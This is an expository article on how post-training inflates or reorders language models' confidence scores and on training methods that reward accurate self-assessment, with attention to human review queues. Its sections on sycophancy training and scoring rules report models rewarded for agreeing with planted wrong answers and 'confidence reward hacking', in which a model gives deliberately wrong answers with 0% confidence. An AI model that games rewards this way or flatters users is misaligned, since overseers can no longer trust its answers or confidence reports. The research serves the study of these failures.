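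Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, again with cross-entropy, and continues with preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Many developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems.

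### Which stage does the damage

Comparing a pretrained model with the finished product mixes the effects of all these stages. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates two of them by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated, while the version that also went through DPO was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes this to DPO not using a proper loss. The evidence comes from one model family, but it suggests that preference training itself harms calibration.

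*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) covers more models but does not separate the stages. It compares pretrained and finished versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. It tests the finished versions with and without the chat template, the fixed format that marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over the six models.

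| Source of the confidence score | Pretrained | Finished, no chat template | Finished, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |
| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |

After post-training, ECE rose for every kind of score, although accuracy also rose by about four percentage points. The increase in ECE varied widely. For option probabilities with the chat template, ECE went from 0.057 to 0.109 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 in Gemma 3 4B. The post-trained Gemma model was right 58% of the time, so putting 100% on every answer would have given it about the same ECE, 0.42. Stated confidence was already poorly calibrated before post-training, so post-training doesn't account for all of its error.

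Fine-tuning does not always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened. The paper did not test preference training, so its finding is compatible with the Mistral result.

Researchers have proposed several more specific causes. Three of these proposed causes are part of preference training itself, namely raters' liking for confident answers, concentration on the preferred answer, and reward for agreeing with the user. The other two, right-or-wrong rewards and the chat format, belong to other parts of post-training.

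### Raters who prefer confident answers

If people tend to choose the more confident of two answers whether or not it is right, the reward model learns to reward confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, and that this makes the language models trained with them overconfident.

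*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF almost inevitably distorts the confidence models express, because raters mark down answers that admit doubt. The paper is philosophical and offers no measurements, but it gives an example of a model whose probabilities are calibrated while its wording is not. The model gives 50 answers at 70% confidence and gets 35 right, yet it words every answer as a flat "The answer is X". Raters see only the wording, so their preferences could remove hedges from the text while leaving the probabilities intact. An organisation would then need access to the probabilities to decide which answers people should review first, because the wording would no longer show doubt.

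Preference training can also help overseers. GPT-4 did much better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, after RLHF. Errors based on misconceptions are often consistent and therefore hard to flag, so removing some of them may be worth a loss of calibration.

### Concentration on the preferred answer

Overconfidence can appear even if raters care only about correctness. Take the same question, where A is right 70% of the time, and suppose the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward is

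$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This keeps growing until p = 1, so the best policy is to answer A every time, with a token probability of 100% and an accuracy of 70%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues (2025), who describe a similar effect called "preference collapse", in which the model ignores alternatives that may be correct and puts too much probability on the preferred answer.

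Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β (the weight on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model), the best new probability p′ for a question with two possible answers satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{(2p-1)/\beta}$$

Here p is both the starting probability of answer A and its true chance of being right. With β = 0.1, three questions change as follows:

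| Chance of being right | Confidence after training | Shown as a whole percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.769 | 77% |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 99% |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 100% |

The questions stay in the same order, because the right-hand side of the formula rises with p. But most of the differences between their scores are now in decimal places that rounding removes. A question with an 80% chance would also show as 100%, so a reviewer could no longer tell it from the one at 90%.

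Preference training preserves the ranking of questions by confidence only if the reward is accurate. Suppose the reward model gives answer A on the first question an undeserved bonus of 0.4, perhaps because the answer sounds authoritative. The model's confidence on that question rises to 0.995, above its confidence of 0.992 on a question it is much more likely to get right. A small β magnifies errors in the reward as well as real differences in quality.

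### Reward for agreeing with the user

People may also prefer answers that agree with them, and training on their preferences can make a model agree with a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether sycophancy training also damages calibration. The experiment trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, giving it 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, 0.2 for hedging and up to 0.5 more for words that express certainty. A control version received ordinary fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

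On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic version. The difference between the sycophantic version and the starting model is well within chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment does not show the collapse named in the paper's title. The test may also have been weak, because MMLU questions contain no user opinion to agree with, and any effect that depends on one would not appear. Sahoo describes the starting model as raw pretrained weights but attributes the small effect partly to its "instruction-tuned resistance". If the model had already been through post-training, the experiment measured only the effect of further post-training.

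Recalibration with 200 marked questions reduced ECE by 40% to 64% in all three versions. Sahoo stresses that the sycophantic version ended with a slightly higher ECE than the control, at 0.042 against 0.037. The starting model ended at 0.060, worse than both, so this comparison doesn't show lasting damage from the sycophantic reward either.

Sycophancy could still be a serious problem for a review desk. If a user suggests a wrong answer and the model becomes more confident in it, cases where both are wrong become less likely to reach reviewers. Testing this would require asking questions with and without a wrong suggestion and comparing how the errors rank by confidence in each condition.

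### Right-or-wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses no human preferences, because a program marks each answer right or wrong. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, a common method of this kind, and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

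ECE can fall during such training simply because the model gets more answers right, so Ma and colleagues also used a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The training raised this overconfidence error from 0.312 to 0.362, a moderate increase for a model that was already very overconfident.

Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward. Without a term that encourages variety, a model earns the full reward only by putting all its probability on correct solutions, so training pushes it to remove probability from every other answer, even when it is unsure. They claim further that every optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct solution, but their proof supports only the weaker claim, since a model that splits its probability between two correct solutions also earns the full reward. They add that extreme confidence learned on training problems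 carries over to similar new ones, where the favoured answer may be wrong.

Ma and colleagues also explain why calibration is hard to restore during the same training. Lowering an overconfident model's confidence means moving probability away from its high-confidence solutions. If those solutions are right more often than the others, as they assume, accuracy falls too. Methods that train a model to report uncertainty have to deal with this conflict between calibration and accuracy.

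### Tests that never penalise a guess

Kalai and colleagues describe a pressure to guess that can act on every stage of training, because developers choose data and methods partly by their effect on test scores. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right would score p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine used this kind of grading.

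Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − t > 0, so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% target, which does not match its formula. This is Chow's rule in points. The threshold of 0.92 for a £4 review and a £50 error corresponds to a penalty of 11.5 points, while the net score in AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point.

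Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* how accuracy scores can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason not to adopt the method.

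The argument identifies an incentive but does not measure how much miscalibration it causes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The incentive most clearly removes abstention, but a model that never abstains may still assign lower probabilities to its guesses. Zhang and colleagues' probe results on models trained only for accuracy suggest that useful information about errors can survive this kind of reward.

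The 2026 article also remarks that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", which could mislead a reader interested in oversight. Calibration there means how closely the model's probability of generating a text matches the text it learned from. A pretrained model asked for an unfamiliar person's birthday may produce a plausible but usually wrong date, because similar passages in its training text contain dates. A model that replies "I don't know" departs from the training text, but it can still report its confidence accurately.

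### The chat format

The chat template also distorts confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed finished models a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed in either the model's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for a stated percentage and 0.27 for a stated phrase. ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

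Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's, which the researchers call an ownership bias. But the researchers asked about all four options for every question, so the models would not have chosen most of the answers presented as their own. Labelling the turn as the model's was enough to raise its confidence, even with no reasoning behind the answer. An organisation can reduce the effect at no cost by moving the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for a score.

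Training affects calibration more than the format does. For option probabilities without the template, the finished models' average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.131 higher than the pretrained models'. Using the template added 0.027. With P(True), the template raised ECE in three models and lowered it in three others.

### Inflated scores and reordered scores

How much any of this hurts oversight depends on whether training changes the order of the scores. Here are five invented answers, two of them wrong, with the scores that a model might give them before training and after two kinds of distortion:

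| Case | Answer | Before | Inflated | Reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| B | Right | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| C | Right | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| D | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| E | Wrong | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| **Errors caught by reviewing scores below 0.8** | | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| **Errors caught by reviewing the two lowest scores** | | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
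| **AUROC** | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Inflation makes the fixed threshold useless, because every score is now above 0.8. A rule based on rank, such as "review the least confident 10%", works as well as before. The organisation can fix the threshold by grading some answers and raising it to 0.94. Reordering damages both rules, and no rescaling that keeps the order can undo the damage. The review queue now contains one error and one right answer, while the other error has the highest score.

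ECE can fail to distinguish the two distortions. The inflated and reordered columns contain the same five numbers, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 60%, so both have an ECE of 0.35 if all five fall into one bin. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* considers AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores uniform inflation, but ignoring uniform inflation is an advantage for a desk with a fixed review budget.

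Sorted by the damage they reveal, the findings fall mostly on the side of inflation:

| Evidence | Finding | What it implies for the order of cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the Mistral-7B family | Worse calibration after post-training | Nothing either way |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | ECE from 0.06 to 0.22 for option probabilities | Nothing either way within one model |
| Ma and colleagues | Higher confidence with less spread | Smaller gaps, which rounding can turn into ties |
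| Sahoo | No significant change in ECE | No sign of damage, in a weak test |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Low AUROC, especially for stated confidence | Weak order in finished models, with no pretrained versions for comparison |
| Kumaran | Nearly identical stated scores from Gemma 4 31B | Order almost entirely lost to ties, cause unknown |

The before-and-after results in the table measure calibration, while the results on ranking come only from finished models. The evidence therefore supports the claim that post-training inflates confidence, but it is plausible and unproven that post-training also destroys the ranking. Stated confidence is more concerning than token probabilities because it ranks errors less well and its round numbers produce more ties.

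Inflated confidence can also reorder a queue that combines several models. In the chat-format experiment, moving an answer into the model's own turn raised the stated confidence by 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.354 for Qwen3 30B. Each model's ranking might stay the same, but in a shared queue Qwen's errors would move above many of Llama's right answers. The same can happen with a single model if training inflates its confidence more on one kind of question than on another.

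Developers' documents seldom show an organisation which distortion it faces. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards it reviewed for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An organisation that changes models should therefore mark a new random sample of answers and check how often answers at the old threshold are right and what share of all errors falls in the least confident tenth of answers. If only the accuracy at the threshold has changed, moving the threshold is enough. If the least confident tenth now contains a smaller share of the errors, the organisation needs a different confidence score, such as token probabilities or a probe.

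## Training models to report their uncertainty accurately

A developer can recalibrate or replace a model's confidence score after training, and can also reward the model during training for assessing itself accurately. The reward has to be highest when the model's stated confidence equals its actual chance of being right.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and the eventual outcome into a penalty. Like the cross-entropy loss in pretraining, it is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. The Brier penalty for a single answer is (q − o)², where q is the stated confidence and o the outcome (1 or 0). If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

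$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

If a model reports probability q for an answer whose chance of being right is p, its expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when q = p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70%, 0.25 if it states 90% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

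Other penalties that look just as sensible lack this property. Under the absolute gap |q − o|, an answer with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected penalty of 0.42 if the model states 70% confidence and 0.30 if it states 100%, so training on this penalty would teach the model to claim certainty.

### From a scoring rule to a reward

To train on a scoring rule, a developer has the model reason about a question, give an answer and write its confidence as a number. A program checks the answer, and the reward depends on both the result and the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a joint reward for the answer and the confidence, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

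$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. A model that reports its true chance p of being right scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This rises with p, so the model also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness term is essential. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt at a hard question and an easier one. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence always earns 0.

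| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Honest attempt, 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0.28 |

With the double penalty, giving up earns a higher expected reward than trying on any question where the chance of success is below 50%. Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with each reward. With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets. On a set of reading questions, training for correctness only gave 63% accuracy on the easy ones and 21% on the hard ones. The double penalty gave 53% and 10%, and the single penalty gave 63% and 20%. The double penalty also destroyed accuracy on one set of maths problems and barely changed it on another, so the calculation identifies risky rewards but doesn't predict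 when a model will exploit them.

Some of the models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Human reviewers would at least receive those cases, but they would be doing work that the models could partly have done.

### What the joint reward costs

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA. The questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of those paragraphs. Three later studies tested the same reward on Qwen3-8B as a baseline for their own methods: Ma and colleagues; Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*; and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. Each table cell compares training for correctness alone with training on the joint reward.

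| Study and task | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Ma and colleagues, maths | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 | 0.53 → 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.73 → 0.82 |
| Fan and colleagues, maths | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.78 → 0.83 |
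| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1% → 55.3% | 0.18 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.82 |

Calibration and ranking improved in every row, while accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +1.2 percentage points. Ma and colleagues, whose theory predicts a conflict between accuracy and calibration, also report that accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME. Their theory may be right that improving calibration tends to reduce accuracy, but Wang and colleagues' result shows that accuracy does not have to fall. Researchers proposing a rival method also have less reason to tune the baseline carefully.

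RLCR's improvement in ranking looks smaller against a stronger baseline. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. Those probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but reviewers who read the lowest-scoring cases first would have gained nothing from RLCR on that task.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

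Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness and, separately, the confidence tokens for being close to a target. The target combines whether this answer is correct with the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same question.

On five sets of maths problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for the joint reward. Merging the two rewards while keeping the rest of the method lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. On code, accuracy was 51.5% for DCPO, 48.2% for the joint reward and 51.4% for correctness-only training.

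Retests of DCPO were less favourable. Fan and colleagues also found it more accurate than the joint reward on maths (72.2% against 68.2%), but worse calibrated (ECE of 0.22 against 0.16). In Wang and colleagues' tests, DCPO was slightly less accurate (64.7% against 65.3%), and its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.82). Separating the rewards seems to protect accuracy in some set-ups, but it does not seem to reliably improve the choice of answers for human review.

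One reason may be that DCPO's confidence reward uses the absolute gap between confidence and target. Ma and colleagues' proof that the method yields calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and the absolute gap is not one. Suppose the two parts of the target have equal weight and 70% of the attempts are right. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones minimizes the average gap by always reporting 0.85, although its chance of being right is 0.70. With a squared gap, its best report would be 0.70.

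### Confidence that settles on a few values

A proper reward makes the honest report the best one, but training may never find it. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per maths question from three open models, and in each model fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the outputs that the model produces. If the model writes a given confidence value with probability π, that value earns an average reward u, and the average over all values is J, then the push on the value's logit is

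$$\pi\,(u - J)$$

If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states its confidence as 0.95 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0.5 in the other one, training pushes it towards 0.5 with a strength of about 0.002. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.05, or 25 times as large. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the joint reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

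Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each training question and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's confidence target is the average of its score and the question's success rate. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for the right answers and 0.3 for the wrong ones. They then draw equal numbers of examples at each target value, so that the model trains on the full range of confidence levels. The model learns confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from the right answers, which keeps it from imitating mistakes.

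The next table gives averages over eight maths sets and eight sets of other questions, all for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other: accuracy | Other: ECE | Other: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Joint reward | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
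| CalibSFT, then joint reward | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 44.0% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.10 | 0.85 | 44.8% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC for the other three reinforcement learning methods tested. Supervised training alone made ranking worse on unfamiliar questions, so it works better as preparation for reinforcement learning than as a substitute for it.

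Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses the share of probability that goes to the first:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

This score can take any value between 0 and 1 and is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce its squared difference from a target like DCPO's without waiting for the model to sample a better number. CREDO also gives more weight in training to answers whose outcome differs most from the score. In a single training run, it reached 75.3% accuracy on maths with an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933.

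They also tested selective prediction, which shows what a review desk would get from the scores. The table gives accuracy on each model's most confident answers, averaged over three runs, and the number of distinct cut-offs its scores allow.

| Training | Maths, top 50% | Maths, top 80% | Code, top 50% | Code, top 80% | Cut-offs, maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 92.7% | 91.5% | 79.7% | 65.2% | 21 and 17 |
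| Joint reward | 95.2% | 91.0% | 80.9% | 60.8% | 15 and 12 |
| DCPO | 95.8% | 94.1% | 86.3% | 67.9% | 22 and 10 |
| CREDO | 98.6% | 96.2% | 88.5% | 68.6% | 372 and 932 |

If an organisation accepted 800 of 1,000 maths answers, about 30 of them would be wrong with CREDO, 72 with the joint reward and 68 with correctness-only training. The joint reward gave a better calibrated model than correctness-only training, but its accepted answers were no more accurate at 80% coverage because it got fewer questions right overall. Part of CREDO's lead also comes from getting more questions right. With so few cut-offs, an organisation also can't freely choose how many answers to review. On code, half of DCPO's answers share its highest confidence value, so no cut-off can separate them.

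An organisation with access to token probabilities can get much of the gain in ranking without any of this training. Fan and colleagues replaced each model's written number with the probability-weighted average of all the numbers it might have written. On maths, this raised the AUROC of the correctness-only model from 0.775 to 0.864. With the same averaging, the joint reward and DCPO reached 0.852 and 0.858. Differences on code were also small compared with the variation between runs. Much of the ranking gain from those two rewards may therefore reflect how the models write down their confidence rather than better knowledge of which answers are wrong. ECE stayed high after averaging (0.19 for the correctness-only model), but recalibration can correct that.

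### Rewards for abstaining

A developer can also reward the model for abstaining when it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues found that the size of this reward made little difference with TruthRL, the best of the three abstention methods they tested. When they raised it from −0.5 to 0.5, the share of trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered fell only from 73.9% to 72.7%. In theory, the effect should be large. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining r, the model gets a higher expected reward from answering when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2, so the change should have raised that threshold from 25% to 75%.

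TruthRL reduced errors, and Zhang and colleagues found that it did so because the training had also taught the model to answer more questions correctly. It chose which answers to withhold about as well as a semantic entropy threshold applied to the original model. At the same coverage, the original model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL withheld wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold. The other two abstention methods fell further behind the accuracy-trained model with a probe than TruthRL did. R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge, had an average error rate of 29.0%, compared with 20.9% for the probe at the same coverage. UCPO, which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training, had 32.0%, compared with 22.6% for the probe.

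Abstention rewards and the joint reward are closely related. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and abstaining earns nothing, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues multiplied by 1 − t. A model with confidence q should answer whenever t is below q. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages such a reward over every t from 0 to 1. For a right answer this gives

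$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \tfrac{1}{2}q^2$$

and for a wrong one −½q², exactly half of RLCR's reward in both cases. A reward with one fixed t teaches a model which side of one threshold it is on, while the average teaches it the whole scale, so the organisation can choose a threshold later. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that honest reports remain optimal if the developer gives some thresholds more weight than others. A developer whose customers review anything below 92% could therefore concentrate the training around that level, although nobody in these studies tried it.

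A model can also flag doubt and answer anyway. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write an uncertainty marker while it is still reasoning. A right answer scores 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scores −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher average score when the chance of being right is below 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, and the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. In a separate test, a probe decided which marked cases to act on, and the system sent 576 of 653 wrong answers to an automatic document search. Of all the cases it sent, 83.2% were wrong, but this is less impressive because the model gets most questions wrong.

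### New domains and answers nobody can check

All these methods need a program or judge to check whether an answer is right. Damani and colleagues checked HotpotQA answers for a word-for-word match with the reference answer, and the code experiments used tests. Much of the work that needs oversight, such as legal advice or a plan for an AI agent, has no such check. One hope is that a model trained on checkable questions will also report its uncertainty accurately in other work.

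The evidence that calibration carries over to new domains is weak. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on six other sets of questions, although its AUROC hardly changed (0.69 and 0.68). RLCR still helped, since correctness-only training had an ECE of 0.46 on those six sets. Wang and colleagues found that ranking got worse as well as calibration, and even their best combinations had an ECE of 0.17 to 0.18 outside maths. CREDO carried over better in one test, with an ECE of 0.117 on maths after training on code, compared with 0.170 for the joint reward and 0.205 for DCPO. But all these tests used questions with known answers, because the researchers could not have measured calibration otherwise. Nobody has shown that calibration carries over to questions where experts disagree.

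Developers could instead use a judge's verdicts as labels. Zhang and colleagues used one language model to mark answers during training and another to mark the final test, so that a model that had learned to exploit the training judge would not look better than it was. Tan, Lin and colleagues list noisy marking and partial credit as unsolved problems for their rewards, which assume each answer is either right or wrong.

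Reviewers' decisions are another source of labels, which a team can collect during normal work by recording whether reviewers confirm each answer. But a model trained on these labels learns to predict whether reviewers will confirm an answer, not whether it is right. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and reviewers confirm every right answer and half of the wrong ones. They will confirm it 80% of the time, so the model minimizes its expected Brier penalty by reporting 80%. The more convincing reviewers find a type of error, the more confidence the model learns to give it, and the less often such errors are sent for review.

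None of the experiments described here gave human reviewers the cases a trained model was unsure about. Wang and colleagues state that their work involved no human subjects, and the selective prediction tests count only the errors among accepted answers. LACIE, a method that Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal published in 2024, is closer in aim because it fine-tunes a model to take its listener into account. Tan, Lin and colleagues report that it encourages a model to abstain when it is unsure. Whether any of these rewards reduces the errors left after review depends on how well people judge the harder cases the training sends them.

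## How well people do on the cases they are sent

The cases that a model is uncertain about are often hard for people too, so a reviewer's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on the review queue. Accuracy on the queue can also change with what the system shows the reviewer and with the mix of cases.

### A fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues used sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each of the 1,918 sentences, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, dropped the runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining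 runs that gave that verdict, which is the self-consistency score applied to verdicts.

The human raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. The paper reports 80.6% accuracy for their majority vote, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, although an appendix gives 84.7%. Both majority-vote figures are below the AI's 87.7%.

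People took over only the 280 sentences (14.6%) where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%, so using the vote there raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Both did worse than on the full set, but the AI's accuracy was 27 points lower and the raters' only 9.

The 280 sentences contained about 111 of the AI's 236 errors. Reviewers never saw the other 125, which were above the cut-off, so even perfect reviewers could have raised accuracy only to 93.5%. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they reported the result on, so 89.3% is probably a little optimistic. A range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on the exact value.

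### What to show the reviewer

Seeing the AI's research could help reviewers work faster or better, but the AI is often wrong on deferred cases. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results plus the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not.

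Only the search results with selected evidence significantly improved raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences. The table compares raters who saw these results with unassisted raters and with raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the other two in its row.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
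|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped raters more than seeing evidence alone when the AI was right, but pulled them towards its errors when it was wrong. Evidence alone also helped when the AI was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. This may be because the AI can find the right quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, while a rater who sees only the quotations can draw the right one.

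Which display is better depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with showing evidence alone, adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raises people's scores by 6.7 points where the AI is right and lowers them by 19 where it is wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right on more than about 74% of the cases. The AI was right on 60.5% of the deferred sentences. An organisation that tested its review screen on a random sample, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, could therefore choose the wrong screen for the cases it defers. This calculation assumes that the gains and losses stay the same on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat evidence alone at higher confidence.

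Raters who saw the AI's verdict with a confidence score still did significantly worse than unassisted raters on sentences where the AI was wrong, even though every score on those sentences was 62% or lower. The verdict alone had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect. The debate had no clear effect, whether the AI was right or wrong. Its display was twice as long as any other, so raters may have ignored it, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

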